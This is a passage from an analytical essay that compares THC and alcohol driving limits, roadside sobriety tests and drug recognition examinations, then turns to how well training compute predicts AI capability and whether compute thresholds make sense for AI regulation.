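If selection by the police were enough to hide a relationship, it should have hidden the one for alcohol too. The THC relationship is real, since chance is very unlikely to produce even a weak correlation in a sample this large, but it is too weak to be of much use in judging one driver. Based on the squared correlations, concentration accounts for roughly 30% of the variation in impairment among drinkers and roughly 1% among cannabis users. Some of the gap might come from the clinical test, which could be better at detecting the effects of alcohol and sedatives than those of cannabis.

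### Days after the last use

Regular users face the opposite error. Fitzgerald and colleagues asked 190 people who used cannabis at least four times a month to abstain for 48 hours before coming to the laboratory. Participants reported last using it a median of three days earlier. The researchers took blood, tested each participant in a 25-minute simulated drive, and counted how many exceeded the blood limits that US states use.

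| Legal limit | Share of participants over it |
|---|---|
| Any measurable THC (0.5 ng/mL or more) | 43% |
| 2 ng/mL | 24% |
| 5 ng/mL | 5% |

Participants over each limit drove no worse than participants under it. The evidence is weak for the 5 ng/mL limit because only ten people were over it, so the comparison could have missed a moderate difference. For the two lower limits, the groups were large enough to make the evidence more convincing.

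The highest reading was 16.2 ng/mL, more than three times the Washington limit. It came from a woman who used cannabis almost every day and said she had stopped two and a half days earlier. The researchers at first suspected that she had smoked that morning. When she smoked in the laboratory, her level rose to 135 ng/mL within 14 minutes, and five hours later it had settled at 16.5, almost the same as before. If recent smoking had caused the first reading, her level should have settled at a different value. Before she smoked in the laboratory, she drove slightly better than average.

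Nobody supervised these participants during the two days, although a saliva test excluded those with signs of recent use. Studies in closed units support the main result but differ in how high the levels were. Fitzgerald and colleagues cite one with 30 residents, none of whom had more than 2.9 ng/mL after a day. In another, at a detoxification unit, levels ranged from 1 to 13 ng/mL between 19 and 61 hours after admission, and one patient stayed above 5 ng/mL for five days. The difference may be due to how heavily people had used cannabis before they arrived.

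Comparing regular users only with one another would not show whether they all drive a little worse than other people. *Driving by frequent cannabis users ‘the morning after’ last use* (2026) compared 65 people who smoked at least four times a week with 65 non-users of similar age and the same sex. Twelve to fifteen hours after smoking, the cannabis users wove no more than the non-users, so their THC levels did not indicate worse driving.

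Legislators therefore have no good THC limit to choose. In the Toronto trial, a limit of 5 ng/mL would have missed most people who had eaten enough THC to impair them. A limit of 2 ng/mL would have caught more of them, but it would also have caught about a quarter of Fitzgerald's participants days after they last used cannabis. Alcohol limits seldom involve this tradeoff because alcohol is usually gone from the blood within a day.

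### What the crash data show

Crashes are a more direct measure of road safety than simulators or coordination tests. In the Virginia Beach study, the source of the previous section's alcohol figures, drivers with THC in their bodies had about 1.25 times the odds of crashing. But cannabis users differ from other drivers in age and sex, and some had also been drinking. When NHTSA adjusted for these differences, the increase disappeared.

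Other research points to a small increase in crash risk. Preuss and colleagues reviewed five meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies. The four that gave an overall odds ratio put it between 1.36 and 2.66. Rogeberg and Elvik, who produced the lowest estimate, also reanalyzed the data behind the two highest and got about 1.25 and 1.55. An increase of a quarter to a half seems plausible, while a BAC of 0.08 was associated with nearly four times the risk in Virginia Beach.

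A legal limit also requires the risk to rise with the concentration. Preuss and colleagues describe an Australian study of 3,398 fatal crashes in which drivers with 5 ng/mL or more had 6.6 times sober drivers' odds of being at fault. The 95% confidence interval ran from 1.5 to 28, so the true figure could be modest or very large. Fitzgerald and colleagues cite a later study of the causes of crashes that found no significant increase in risk even above 5 ng/mL.

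The most direct support for a THC limit comes from a Belgian study by Kuypers, Legrand and colleagues (2012). *A Case-Control Study Estimating Accident Risk for Alcohol, Medicines and Illegal Drugs* compared blood samples from 337 injured drivers with samples from 2,726 drivers whom police had stopped at random. Few earlier studies had blood samples for both groups. It reported that crash risk depended on THC concentration and became significant at 2 ng/mL. But only five of the injured drivers had used cannabis alone, with one below 2 ng/mL, two between 2 and 5, and two above 5. The odds ratios for these three groups were 6.6, 24.8 and 14.3, and the interval for the 2 to 5 ng/mL group ran from 2.6 to 239. For alcohol alone, the study had 99 injured drivers, and risk rose steadily with concentration. Five drivers are too few to show where a THC limit should be, or even whether the risk keeps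 rising above 5 ng/mL.

Crash studies also misclassify drivers, which is the problem they are supposed to check for, because researchers identify cannabis users by the THC in their blood. The "exposed" group therefore includes regular users who last smoked days earlier, and the "unexposed" group may include impaired drivers whose THC had already dropped out of the blood. Both mistakes make cannabis look safer than it is. If drivers with THC in their blood have a crash risk close to that of sober drivers, that is weak evidence that driving while high is safe, and stronger evidence that blood THC is a bad way to identify drivers who are high.

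### Why legislators set THC limits anyway

Besides per se laws, there are effect-based laws, which require the prosecutor to prove that the drug impaired the driver, and zero-tolerance laws, which ban any detectable amount. Zinberg, in *The elusive search for a roadside cannabis DUI test*, counts six US states that currently have per se limits between 1 and 5 ng/mL and a dozen with zero tolerance, while Colorado only lets a jury infer impairment from 5 ng/mL. Australia, Belgium and France test saliva instead of blood. This is quicker at the roadside, but Arkell and colleagues found similar errors with saliva limits, and Fitzgerald and Marcotte, in *Per se driving under the influence of cannabis statutes*, note that THC can be detectable in saliva for 12 to 24 hours.

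European limits serve different purposes. England and Wales introduced theirs in 2015. Their THC limit of 2 ng/mL comes close to zero tolerance, while the limits for most medicines are higher and reflect the risk to road safety. Such a low limit is easier to defend where cannabis is illegal, because the law already forbids the conduct it detects. Norway's limits date from 2012 and follow the steps of its alcohol law. Norway treats 1.3 ng/mL of THC as equivalent to a BAC of 0.02, 3 ng/mL as equivalent to 0.05 and 9 ng/mL as equivalent to 0.12, and penalties increase accordingly. Graded penalties make sense only if drivers with more THC are usually more impaired, and the data from Hjelmeland and colleagues offer little support for that.

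The most practical argument for a blood limit is that a violation is easier to prove. *Cannabis and Driving* points out that effect-based laws are hard to enforce because experts have no agreed way to measure how much a drug has impaired someone's driving. With a limit, lawyers may still dispute the laboratory's margin of error, but a jury does not have to judge how badly someone walked along a line.

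In *State v. Fraser* (2022), the Supreme Court of Washington rejected Douglas Fraser's challenge to the state's 5 ng/mL THC law. A state trooper had stopped Fraser for speeding and erratic driving in 2017. Fraser had tremors and did badly on several roadside tests, and his blood contained 9.4 ng/mL of THC, give or take 2.5. He said he had last smoked at least 20 hours earlier. Zinberg reports that the judges relied on research linking 5 ng/mL to recent use in most people, and recent use to impaired driving, though they acknowledged that the science was weaker than for alcohol. According to *DUI Conviction May Be Based on Cannabis Level, Not Impairment*, they also accepted that the limit could deter people from driving in the first few hours after using cannabis.

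A THC limit would be valuable if it deterred people from driving while impaired by cannabis. Zinberg cites a survey in which 53% of cannabis users had driven within an hour of using the drug, when impairment is likely to be at its worst. For occasional users who smoke, a limit gives roughly the right incentive, because waiting a few hours lowers both their blood level and the danger. But a daily user may wait until he is safe to drive and still be over the limit, so he can reliably comply only by giving up either cannabis or driving.

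Logan and colleagues also object that users have no practical way to know their THC level before they drive, whereas drinkers can count drinks or buy a breath tester. A compute threshold is more like the alcohol limit in this respect, because developers can estimate their training compute before they start. Cannabis users can more easily follow advice about how long to wait. Logan and colleagues suggest four to six hours after smoking cannabis and six to eight after eating it, and researchers at the University of Sydney (2021) recommend three to ten hours, depending on the dose and how the person took it. But police cannot easily check how long a driver has waited, so a waiting time works better as public advice than as a legal rule.

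The accuracy studies don't settle whether THC limits prevent crashes. A limit that misjudges many drivers could still prevent crashes if it deterred enough people from driving after using cannabis. Scotland's lower alcohol limit gives some reason for doubt, because it had no clear effect on accidents when police did no more breath tests than before. The effect of a THC limit probably depends even more on enforcement, since taking blood is slower and more expensive than giving a breath test.

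The defence that limits only have to be right on average is weaker for cannabis than for alcohol. Vermont's *Report on Drug Per Se Limit* reasonably notes that a limit does not imply that everyone above it is impaired or that everyone below it is fit to drive. This is true of alcohol too, but in the Norwegian data, 97% of drivers with the highest alcohol levels were clinically impaired, against 55% of those with the highest THC levels. If everyone in these two groups were convicted on the blood test alone, 3% of those convicted for alcohol and 45% of those convicted for cannabis would have shown no clinical signs of impairment. Police had already apprehended all of these drivers, and the share of mistaken convictions would probably be higher at a random checkpoint.

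A limit can also help impaired drivers who are below it avoid prosecution. Logan and colleagues observe that the public comes to treat a per se limit as the line between legal and illegal driving, and that prosecutors seldom charge drinkers with a BAC below 0.08. If prosecutors treated a 5 ng/mL limit the same way, about half of the arrested drivers who had used only cannabis would not be charged. To convict the impaired ones, prosecutors would have to rely on evidence of how they drove and how they behaved at the roadside.

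## Are tests of behaviour more accurate than blood limits?

The roadside tests that US police use measure impairment less directly than they appear to. They check how well a driver balances and follows instructions, which seems more direct than measuring a drug in the blood, just as testing what an AI model can do seems more direct than counting its training compute. But researchers designed the roadside tests to predict a driver's BAC, which a breath test estimates more accurately. For cannabis, the roadside tests seem slightly better at detecting impairment than a THC limit, but in a large randomised trial, officers judged about half of the people who had smoked a placebo to be impaired.

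### The three roadside tests

NHTSA began sponsoring research on roadside tests in 1975, and police have used the three resulting tests since 1981. In each test, the officer counts clues, which are specific signs or mistakes.

| Test | What the driver does | Possible clues | Clues that indicate a BAC of 0.08 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal gaze nystagmus | Follows a pen or small light with the eyes | 6 | 4 |
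| Walk-and-turn | Takes nine heel-to-toe steps along a line, turns, and takes nine back | 8 | 2 |
| One-leg stand | Holds one foot about six inches off the ground for 30 seconds while counting aloud | 4 | 2 |

Nystagmus is an involuntary jerking of the eyes. About half of sober people show a little of it when they look as far as they can to one side. Alcohol strengthens the jerking and makes it start closer to the centre. The officer checks whether each eye fails to follow a moving object smoothly, whether it jerks distinctly at its furthest point, and whether the jerking starts within 45 degrees of straight ahead. Tharp, Burns and Moskowitz (1981), in *Development and Field Test of Psychophysical Tests for DWI Arrest*, describe pilot work in which the jerking began at about 41 degrees in people with a BAC of 0.10. Experienced drinkers cannot stop the jerking, although they can often walk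 a line while drunk.

The other two tests divide the driver's attention. In the walk-and-turn, the driver must stand heel to toe while listening to the instructions. Drunk volunteers could typically keep their balance or take in the instructions, but not both. Losing balance at this stage is a clue, as are starting too early, stopping, leaving a gap between heel and toe, stepping off the line, raising the arms, turning incorrectly and taking the wrong number of steps. The one-leg stand lasts 30 seconds because people with a BAC of 0.10 could often balance for 20 to 25.

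Some people do badly at these tests when sober. Tharp and colleagues advised officers to give only the eye test to people over 65 and to people with back, leg or middle-ear problems. They advised the same for people at least 50 pounds overweight, who struggle with the one-leg stand. Even on the eye test, about 3% of people show early jerking of the eyes with no alcohol in their bodies.

### From the laboratory to San Diego

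The three tests came from a much longer list that included tongue twisters, picking up coins and squeezing a grip meter. Burns and Moskowitz (1977), in *Psychophysical Tests for DWI Arrest*, ruled out anything that would burden an officer with equipment or hold his attention for long, because an officer at the roadside has to watch for danger and keep a hand free for his weapon. They then had ten officers give six tests to 238 people with BACs between 0 and 0.15, and decide whom they would arrest under a limit of 0.10.

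The officers made the right decision for 76% of participants but wrongly chose to arrest many who were under the limit. A fixed scoring rule was correct for 83%, and the best three tests did about as well as all six. The figure for the three tests is probably a little too high, because the researchers chose those tests using the same people on whom they calculated it.

The 1981 study was a fairer check, since it used new volunteers. Tharp and colleagues gave 296 people three drinks of orange juice with varying amounts of vodka, or none, and ten officers tested them. The officers correctly classified 81% of them as above or below a BAC of 0.10. Their BAC estimates were off by an average of 0.03, a large error next to a limit of 0.10. When a second person scored the same performance, or the same volunteer came back for another session at the same dose, the two results correlated between 0.60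 and 0.80.

Those figures all come from the laboratory. The 1981 study also included a limited field trial, in which police filled in forms on 3,128 drivers they had stopped, but officers never gave a sobriety test to many of those who had been drinking. Stuster and Burns (1998), in *Validation of the Standardized Field Sobriety Test Battery at BACs Below 0.10*, worked with seven officers from the San Diego police's alcohol unit in 1996. Whenever one of them stopped a driver who showed signs of having drunk alcohol, he gave the three tests, wrote down an estimate of the driver's BAC, and only then took a breath sample. The results for 297 drivers were:

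| | BAC of 0.08 or more | BAC below 0.08 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officer estimated 0.08 or more | 210 | 24 | 234 |
| Officer estimated below 0.08 | 4 | 59 | 63 |
| Total | 214 | 83 | 297 |

Overall, officers were right in 269 of 297 cases, or 91%. They identified 210 of the 214 drivers who were over the limit, a sensitivity of 98%. But they correctly judged only 59 of the 83 drivers who were under the limit, a specificity of 71%, and wrongly judged the other 29% to be over it.

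Both results are possible because 72% of the drivers were over the limit. An officer who skipped the tests and judged every driver to be over the limit would have been right 72% of the time, with a specificity of zero. The high share of drivers over the limit also explains why 90% of the officers' positive estimates were correct. If only one driver in ten had been over the limit, about 27% of positive estimates would have been correct at the same sensitivity and specificity. Officers at real checkpoints would probably do better than that, because most drivers there have drunk nothing and should pass the tests more often than San Diego drivers who had drunk something.

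Stuster and Burns argued that the true accuracy was as high as 94%. Nine of the 24 false alarms had a BAC between 0.07 and 0.08, which they considered within the breath tester's margin of error, and a tenth was a driver under 21, for whom any alcohol was illegal. Counting these ten as correct raises the specificity to 83%. But they made no similar adjustment for drivers who measured just over 0.08. Some of these drivers may really have been just under it, and the study still counted the officers as right about them. Other false alarms were well below the limit, including two drivers with BACs of 0.02 and 0.028, and a psychiatric patient at 0.05 whose condition helped to explain her behaviour.

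The study also gives counts for each test on its own, from which sensitivity and specificity follow:

| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Eye test | 98% | 63% |
| Walk-and-turn | 92% | 47% |
| One-leg stand | 92% | 59% |
| Officer's overall estimate | 98% | 71% |

More than half of the drivers under the limit failed the walk-and-turn by the official cutoff. The officers did better than any single test because they could weigh all three together with the driver's speech and appearance. They also sometimes departed from the scoring rules. In seven of the 24 false alarms, the driver had shown too few eye clues to justify the officer's estimate. The 91% is therefore the accuracy of seven specialists using the tests, and less experienced officers might not match it.

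An earlier field study had errors in the other direction. *A Colorado Validation Study of the Standardized Field Sobriety Test (SFST) Battery* (Burns and Anderson, 1995) found that 93% of arrests were correct when judged against a BAC of 0.05. Only 64% of decisions to release a driver were correct, which means that more than a third of the released drivers were over that level.

### A test of blood alcohol, not of driving

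All of these accuracy figures measure agreement with BAC, including the 76% and 83% from the 1977 study, which also included a driving test. A critic can fairly object that the researchers checked one proxy against another.

The designers knew this. Tharp and colleagues wrote that using breath readings was a problem, because tolerance varies and there is no single level at which everyone becomes impaired. They used the readings anyway as "the most objective criterion available". Stuster and Burns wrote that people who expect the tests to measure driving impairment have misunderstood them. They argued that driving is too complex to measure at the roadside, so the designers looked for reliable signs of BAC and left it to other research to connect BAC with driving. Some judges distrust the eye test because it looks nothing like driving. Stuster and Burns reply that it only has to predict BAC,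 which it does better than the other two tests.

For alcohol this is a good reply. Crash studies link BAC to danger, so a sign that predicts BAC also gives some indication of danger. A false alarm also does limited harm, because the tests only help an officer decide whether to make an arrest, and a breath test can then correct the mistake. But the reply means that nobody should present a failed test in court as direct proof of bad driving. The San Diego report is inconsistent on this point, since its own appendix says the tests provide "validated indicators of impairment".

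The reply fails for cannabis because THC levels are a poor guide to how well a person drives. Even a test that predicted those levels perfectly would not identify impaired drivers. A study of drinkers also doesn't show whether two clues on the walk-and-turn test indicate impairment in someone who has smoked cannabis. To find that out, researchers have to compare the tests with actual driving.

### Officers and a placebo

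Marcotte, Umlauf and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Field Sobriety Tests for Identifying Drivers Under the Influence*, studied police sobriety tests as part of the San Diego trial that had found no link between THC levels and driving. They randomly assigned 184 cannabis users to smoke a cigarette with THC (121 people) or a placebo with almost none (63 people). Eleven police officers, all instructors in drug recognition, tested the participants without knowing who had smoked THC. The officers used the walk-and-turn, the one-leg stand, touching the nose with a fingertip, a check of whether the eyes can cross, and a balance test with closed eyes. The study left out the nystagmus test, mainly because THC is unlikely to affect it.

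About 70 minutes after the participants smoked, the officers judged 81% of the THC group and 49% of the placebo group to be impaired. The tests therefore detect an effect of cannabis, but a participant who had smoked no THC was almost as likely to be judged impaired as not.

The officers rarely considered another explanation for a bad performance. They recorded whether they thought each person had smoked real cannabis. Among the 128 people they judged impaired and made a guess about, they believed 127 had smoked it. About a quarter of the people they judged impaired had smoked the placebo. Marcotte and colleagues suggest confirmation bias as a possible reason. The officers knew that some participants would receive THC and that the researchers had screened out people with significant medical conditions, so cannabis was the obvious explanation for a bad performance.

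The researchers also compared the officers' judgments with driving in a simulator:

| Compared with | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the person had smoked THC | 81% | 51% |
| Whether the person drove badly in the simulator | 81% | 36% |

By the simulator measure, 68 people were impaired and 112 were not. Going by the percentages, officers flagged 55 of the first group and 72 of the second. The chance that a random participant was an impaired driver was 38%. For someone who failed the roadside tests, it was 43%, so the tests gave officers only a little information about driving.

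This is still slightly better than a blood limit. In the simulator experiment by Arkell and colleagues, a limit of 5 ng/mL had a sensitivity and specificity of 48% each when both drives were counted together, which is no better than chance. The two studies differed in their participants, timing and definition of impairment, so the comparison is rough.

Some clues were much more useful than others. Swaying on one leg was among the best, as 91% of people who drove badly did it, compared with 65% of those who drove normally. Trembling eyelids on the balance test were useless, since 79% of both the THC group and the placebo group had them. Examiners also ask people to estimate when 30 seconds have passed, on the theory that cannabis distorts the sense of time, but the THC group was slightly more accurate than the placebo group. A shorter list of clues might well do better, though researchers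 would have to test it on new people.

The officers might have made fewer mistakes on a real road, where they could have watched the person drive and asked questions. Marcotte and colleagues also point out that a simulator doesn't fully reproduce real driving, which may account for some of the disagreement. But harshness by the officers doesn't fully explain the high failure rate among sober people. The walk-and-turn seems to be hard for many people who are fit to drive. By the standard cutoff of two clues, 56% of the placebo group failed it, close to the 53% of drivers under the alcohol limit who failed it in San Diego a quarter of a century earlier.

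Most earlier experiments reported fewer failures on a placebo, from none to 35%, although 58% failed the walk-and-turn in one of them. None of these studies used trained officers, and some let participants practise first. Practice probably matters, because both groups in the 2023 trial improved each time they repeated the tests. A driver at the roadside is usually taking them for the first time.

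### The drug recognition examination

When a driver seems impaired but has too little alcohol in his blood to explain it, police can call a drug recognition expert, an officer with extra training in the signs of different drugs. The Supreme Court of New Jersey's *State v. Michael Olenowski* (2023) sets out the twelve steps of the examination:

1. a breath test for alcohol
2. an interview with the arresting officer
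3. a preliminary examination and a first pulse check
4. eye examinations
5. four divided-attention tests, including the walk-and-turn and one-leg stand
6. a check of vital signs and a second pulse reading
7. a measurement of the pupils in a dark room
8. a check of muscle tone
9. a search for injection sites
10. questioning of the driver
11. the examiner's opinion
12. a laboratory test of blood or urine

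In step 11, the examiner compares the findings with a chart of seven drug categories and gives an opinion on which, if any, fit.

Field studies of this method have found that examiners' judgments usually agree with laboratory tests. In Minnesota in 1993, tests found an impairing drug in 84.5% of 71 drivers whom examiners had judged to be under the influence. In Canada in 2009, the examiner named the right type of drug in 92% of 1,349 evaluations. In a study of 2,982 cases from Quebec, published in 2021, the figure was 89%.

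These numbers are less impressive than they look because police had already arrested the drivers for seeming impaired. In Quebec, 98% had at least one potentially impairing drug in their bodies, so an examiner who said "drugs" for every driver would have been right 98% of the time. Naming the right type of drug is harder, and the judges reasonably gave examiners credit for it. But examiners also speak to the arresting officer and question the driver, who often admits what he took. The studies cannot show how much examiners learned from checking pupils and pulse and how much from these conversations.

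The studies also lack data on most of the drivers whom examiners correctly cleared, which is needed to calculate specificity. When an examiner decides that a driver is not impaired by drugs, police usually don't send a sample to the laboratory, so nobody finds out whether the examiner was right.

New Jersey's records include 105 cases from 2017 and 2018 in which the laboratory found no drugs. Examiners had judged 82 of these drivers to be impaired by drugs, so the defence put the false positive rate at 78%. The state put it at 3%, but the Supreme Court of New Jersey pointed out that the state had divided the false positives by all cases instead of only the drug-free ones. The court rejected the 78% too. A sample taken late can miss a drug that was there earlier, and laboratories do not detect every new drug. Missing cases are another reason to doubt the 78%, since including any driver whom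 an examiner cleared without a laboratory test would have lowered it.

The weight a jury should give an examiner's opinion depends heavily on how often examiners flag drug-free drivers, which is unknown. Suppose examiners flag 90% of drivers who have taken drugs, roughly in line with the New Jersey data. If they also flag 78% of drug-free drivers, a flag multiplies the odds of drug use by 0.90 ÷ 0.78, or about 1.2, and is nearly worthless as evidence. If they flag only 10% of drug-free drivers, it multiplies the odds by nine.

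Laboratory experiments avoid the selection problem because researchers decide who gets a drug. Two such studies from the 1990s found lower accuracy. The New Jersey judges gave them little weight, partly because the doses may have been lower than what people take in real life, and partly because a blinded experiment has to leave out steps such as questioning the driver about drug use. The objection about doses is fair, but leaving out the questions also lets an experiment test the physical signs by themselves.

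Even perfect agreement with the laboratory would only show that examiners can detect drugs. Most New Jersey samples are urine, in which many drugs remain detectable for about three days. Researchers validated the examiners' test of behaviour against a chemical, as they had with the roadside tests for alcohol, but the presence of a drug in a sample is a much worse guide to impairment than the level of alcohol in blood.

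### What courts have made of it

New Jersey has no per se limit for drugs, so prosecutors must prove impairment. Michael Olenowski's conviction rested partly on an examiner's opinion, and his appeal led to the most thorough court review of the method. A specially appointed judge heard 16 expert witnesses over 42 days. Two lawyers' associations, the National College for DUI Defense and the New Jersey State Bar Association, argued in a brief (NCDD and NJSBA, 2023) that the state had not shown that the method was scientifically reliable.

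The court had recently adopted a standard for expert evidence under which judges consider whether anyone has tested the method, whether studies of it have passed peer review, how often it is wrong, what rules govern its use, and whether the relevant scientists accept it. In November 2023 the court ruled five to two that examiners may testify. It found the evidence on testing and error rates "largely inconclusive" but did not think this was enough to exclude a standardised and widely used method.

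Under the judges' conditions, an examiner may say only that the findings are "consistent with" the use of certain types of drug, not that drugs impaired the driver. Police must make a reasonable attempt to get a laboratory test, and the defence must have a fair chance to challenge the examiner. The court also asked a committee to consider standard instructions for juries. Because the testimony against Olenowski had gone beyond these limits, the court threw out his convictions, though he had died by then.

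The two dissenting judges would have excluded the evidence. They argued that no study in the record had tested whether examiners can identify impairment, and that practical obstacles to testing a method are no reason to trust it. The dissent seems stronger on the science. The majority answered that excluding examiners would leave courts with the untrained impressions of ordinary officers, which could be worse.

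Most other courts, including the highest courts of Washington and Nebraska, have let examiners testify. Several have avoided the scientific question by treating the testimony as specialised knowledge instead of science. Michigan's Court of Appeals excluded such testimony in 2022, in *People v. Bowden*, holding that the studies showed examiners could detect a drug in the body but not how impaired a driver was. The prosecution's only witness for the method was an officer. The New Jersey and Michigan courts reached opposite results, but they agreed that the examination does not prove impairment. According to Marcotte and colleagues, Massachusetts' highest court took a similar view of roadside tests for cannabis in 2017, finding no scientific agreement on whether they indicate intoxication.

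In a later case, a New Jersey court convicted Jonathan Carambot of driving under the influence of drugs based on what police officers saw, without an examiner or any evidence that he had drunk alcohol. In a ruling published by New Jersey Courts, an appeals court held that prosecutors need some independent evidence of drug impairment beyond the observations of ordinary witnesses.

Requiring both poor performance and evidence of a drug is sensible, because each test can correct some of the other's errors. A laboratory test can clear a driver who is clumsy or ill, and a good performance can help a driver with traces of an old dose. The combination protects regular cannabis users least. They may test positive for days after their last use, and about half of the users in the placebo group failed the roadside tests, so a sober regular user could easily fail both.

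### Newer tests

Researchers are looking for better signs of impairment than balance and eye movements. One approach records brain activity with near-infrared light and trains a computer model to recognise the pattern of a person impaired by THC. The researchers first had to decide which participants were impaired, and *Identification of ∆9-tetrahydrocannabinol (THC) impairment using functional brain imaging* explains that no accepted objective definition exists. The police examination was not good enough, since the officer had judged over 21% of participants impaired after a placebo. The researchers instead used two clinical raters and an algorithm based on heart rate and how intoxicated people said they felt. A model built this way is trained to match clinicians' judgements, and it is not yet known whether it can identify dangerous drivers.

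Measuring the driving itself would avoid much of this difficulty. *Protocol for the REVELIO test-track pilot study* (Deuber, Bechny and colleagues, 2026) describes a Swiss trial in which recreational cannabis users drive a real car on a closed track while a system in the car records data on the vehicle and the driver. The trial is meant to show whether such a system could detect cannabis impairment as it happens. The protocol appeared in October 2026 and contains no results.

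The trial is randomised but not blinded, so participants will know whether they have had cannabis and may drive more cautiously if they have. A working system would also have to distinguish impairment from ordinary variation in driving. That may be difficult, since even sober drivers' weaving varied a good deal in the experiment by Arkell and colleagues.

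## How closely does training compute track what a model can do?

Among models that one developer builds in the same way at about the same time, training compute predicts general ability quite well. It is a worse predictor when models were built in different years or with different training methods, and it is probably worst for the specific abilities that make a model dangerous. Each year, better algorithms also reduce the compute needed for a given ability, perhaps by a factor of six. In December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that most of the models it had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train.

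### From compute to prediction error to ability

The case for compute thresholds starts with scaling laws, which are formulas that researchers fit to the results of many training runs. They relate the size of a run to the model's pretraining loss, its average error in predicting text. A common version is

loss = E + A ÷ Nᵅ + B ÷ Dᵝ

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Researchers estimate the other five numbers from experiments. E is the error that would remain no matter how large the training run, because text is not perfectly predictable. The other two terms shrink as the model and its training data grow, but each further reduction takes more compute than the last.

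Because the formula has separate terms for parameters and data, the loss depends on how a developer divides the compute between them. A very large model trained on too little text still has a high loss. *How Small Can 6G Reason?* (2026) describes the study that made this point, which drew on more than 400 models. The study led to Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, or about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP at six operations per parameter per token. Chinchilla outperformed Gopher, a model four times its size, although both used the same compute budget.

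A model with lower loss is usually more capable, because predicting text well takes knowledge and skill. To predict the answer to an arithmetic problem, for example, a model more or less has to solve it. But loss is an average over all kinds of text, so researchers also compare compute with ability directly.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores by 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale. Models and benchmarks share the scale, so a model should score 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals its capability. The original GPT-4 comes out at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65. Capability rises in a roughly straight line with the logarithm of training compute:

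capability = k × ln(compute) + b

In this formula, k is how much capability rises with extra compute, and b reflects the quality of the algorithms and data. Across three families of Meta's Llama models, k averaged 0.168. Ten times as much compute therefore adds 0.168 × ln 10, or about 0.39, which is a little over a third of the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

A particular skill can improve suddenly even when general capability rises smoothly with compute. *How Small Can 6G Reason?* describes research in which models trained with less than about 10²² FLOP did little better than guessing on modular arithmetic and on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Scores rose sharply for models in the 10²³ range.

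### What supporters and critics argued in 2024

Heim and Koessler made the most detailed early case for compute as a regulatory measure. Developers can estimate it before training, and outsiders can check it without revealing proprietary details. Training with more compute costs more, so rules based on compute fall mainly on developers who can afford to comply. But Heim and Koessler called compute "only a crude proxy for model capabilities" and wanted regulators to use it mainly to choose which models to examine more closely.

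Sara Hooker, who then led the AI company Cohere's research lab, argued the same year that the relation between compute and risk was too unstable to support such rules. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), which draws on her essay, lists several ways to improve a model without a matching increase in compute, such as removing duplicates from the training data or giving the model tools. It also notes that Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, outperformed the much larger Falcon 180B, and that Aya 23 8B outperformed BLOOM 176B.

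These examples are weaker than they look because they compare parameter counts, not compute. As Chinchilla showed, training a small model on a lot of text can use as much compute as training a much larger one. The better models were also newer than the ones they beat. The examples are good evidence that the relation between compute and capability changes over time, but they don't show that compute is a poor guide to capability among models of the same generation.

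Heim and Koessler accepted that better algorithms would weaken any fixed threshold, but thought the change might be gradual enough to give regulators time to adjust. They also left fine-tuning out of the count because it used so little compute, while citing estimates that improvements made after pretraining could be worth a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. In hindsight this was a warning sign, because a compute threshold will miss a step that adds a lot of capability but uses little compute.

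Since then, Hooker's objection has become stronger. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) calls the claim that training compute determines capability "empirically false at the frontier", but still considers thresholds useful for finding models that might be highly capable. Compute alone doesn't determine capability, but it still matters a great deal. With the same algorithms and data, a larger training run usually produces a better model.

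### How fast better algorithms shift the relation

Ho and colleagues also estimated how quickly algorithmic efficiency improves. They took the value of k from the Llama families, since models in one family share the same algorithms and data and differ mainly in compute. They then used it to calculate b for the most capable models released over time. On average b rose by 0.297 a year. To reach a fixed capability, developers therefore needed less compute each year, by a factor of

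e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

Suppose a developer first reaches some ability with 10²⁶ FLOP, and the compute needed then falls sixfold each year. Another developer would need about 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP after one year and 2.8 × 10²⁴ after two. The requirement would fall below 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of the original amount, after about 15 months.

The factor of six is very uncertain. It depends heavily on k, and each of the three Llama families had only four models. The original Llama family gives a factor of 5, Llama 2 gives 4, and Llama 3.1 gives 20. After also allowing for statistical error, Ho and colleagues put the range at 1 to 50, so their data are consistent with anything from almost no progress to extremely fast progress. When they tracked the models with the best algorithms at each date instead of the most capable models, they got a factor of 9, with a range of 3 to 40. This second estimate may be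 more relevant to a regulator worried about missing dangerous models, because the first small training run to reach a dangerous ability will probably come from a developer with unusually good algorithms.

Other sources differ almost as widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the historical gain at 2 to 6 times a year, while *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, cites estimates from 3 to 60 times. The table applies the lowest of these figures, the central estimate of six, and the highest to an ability that first took 10²⁶ FLOP.

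| Yearly gain in efficiency | Compute needed after one year | Compute needed after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | 2.5 × 10²⁵ |
| 6 times | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ |
| 60 times | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 2.8 × 10²² |

After two years, the highest and lowest answers differ by a factor of 900.

Even larger figures circulate, but they measure the price of using a model, not the compute needed to train it. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites research in which the price of using a model with a fixed capability fell by a factor of 9 to 900 per year. Part of that fall came from cheaper chips and changes in pricing, and part came from extra training that makes models cheaper to run, which increases training compute.

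The amount of alcohol that causes a given level of impairment hardly changes over time, but the amount of training compute needed for a given capability falls every year. If alcohol behaved like compute, with the amount needed falling sixfold each year, a driver with a BAC of 0.013 next year would be as impaired as a driver at 0.08 now, and the year after that 0.002 would be enough. Legislators would have to keep cutting the limit without knowing whether to divide it by 2 or by 20 each time.

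Updating the number would not fix a cannabis limit, because the same THC level can accompany different degrees of impairment in occasional and daily users. Regular updates would fix most of the problem with a compute threshold if efficiency gains were its only flaw and someone could measure them accurately.

### Do small developers benefit equally?

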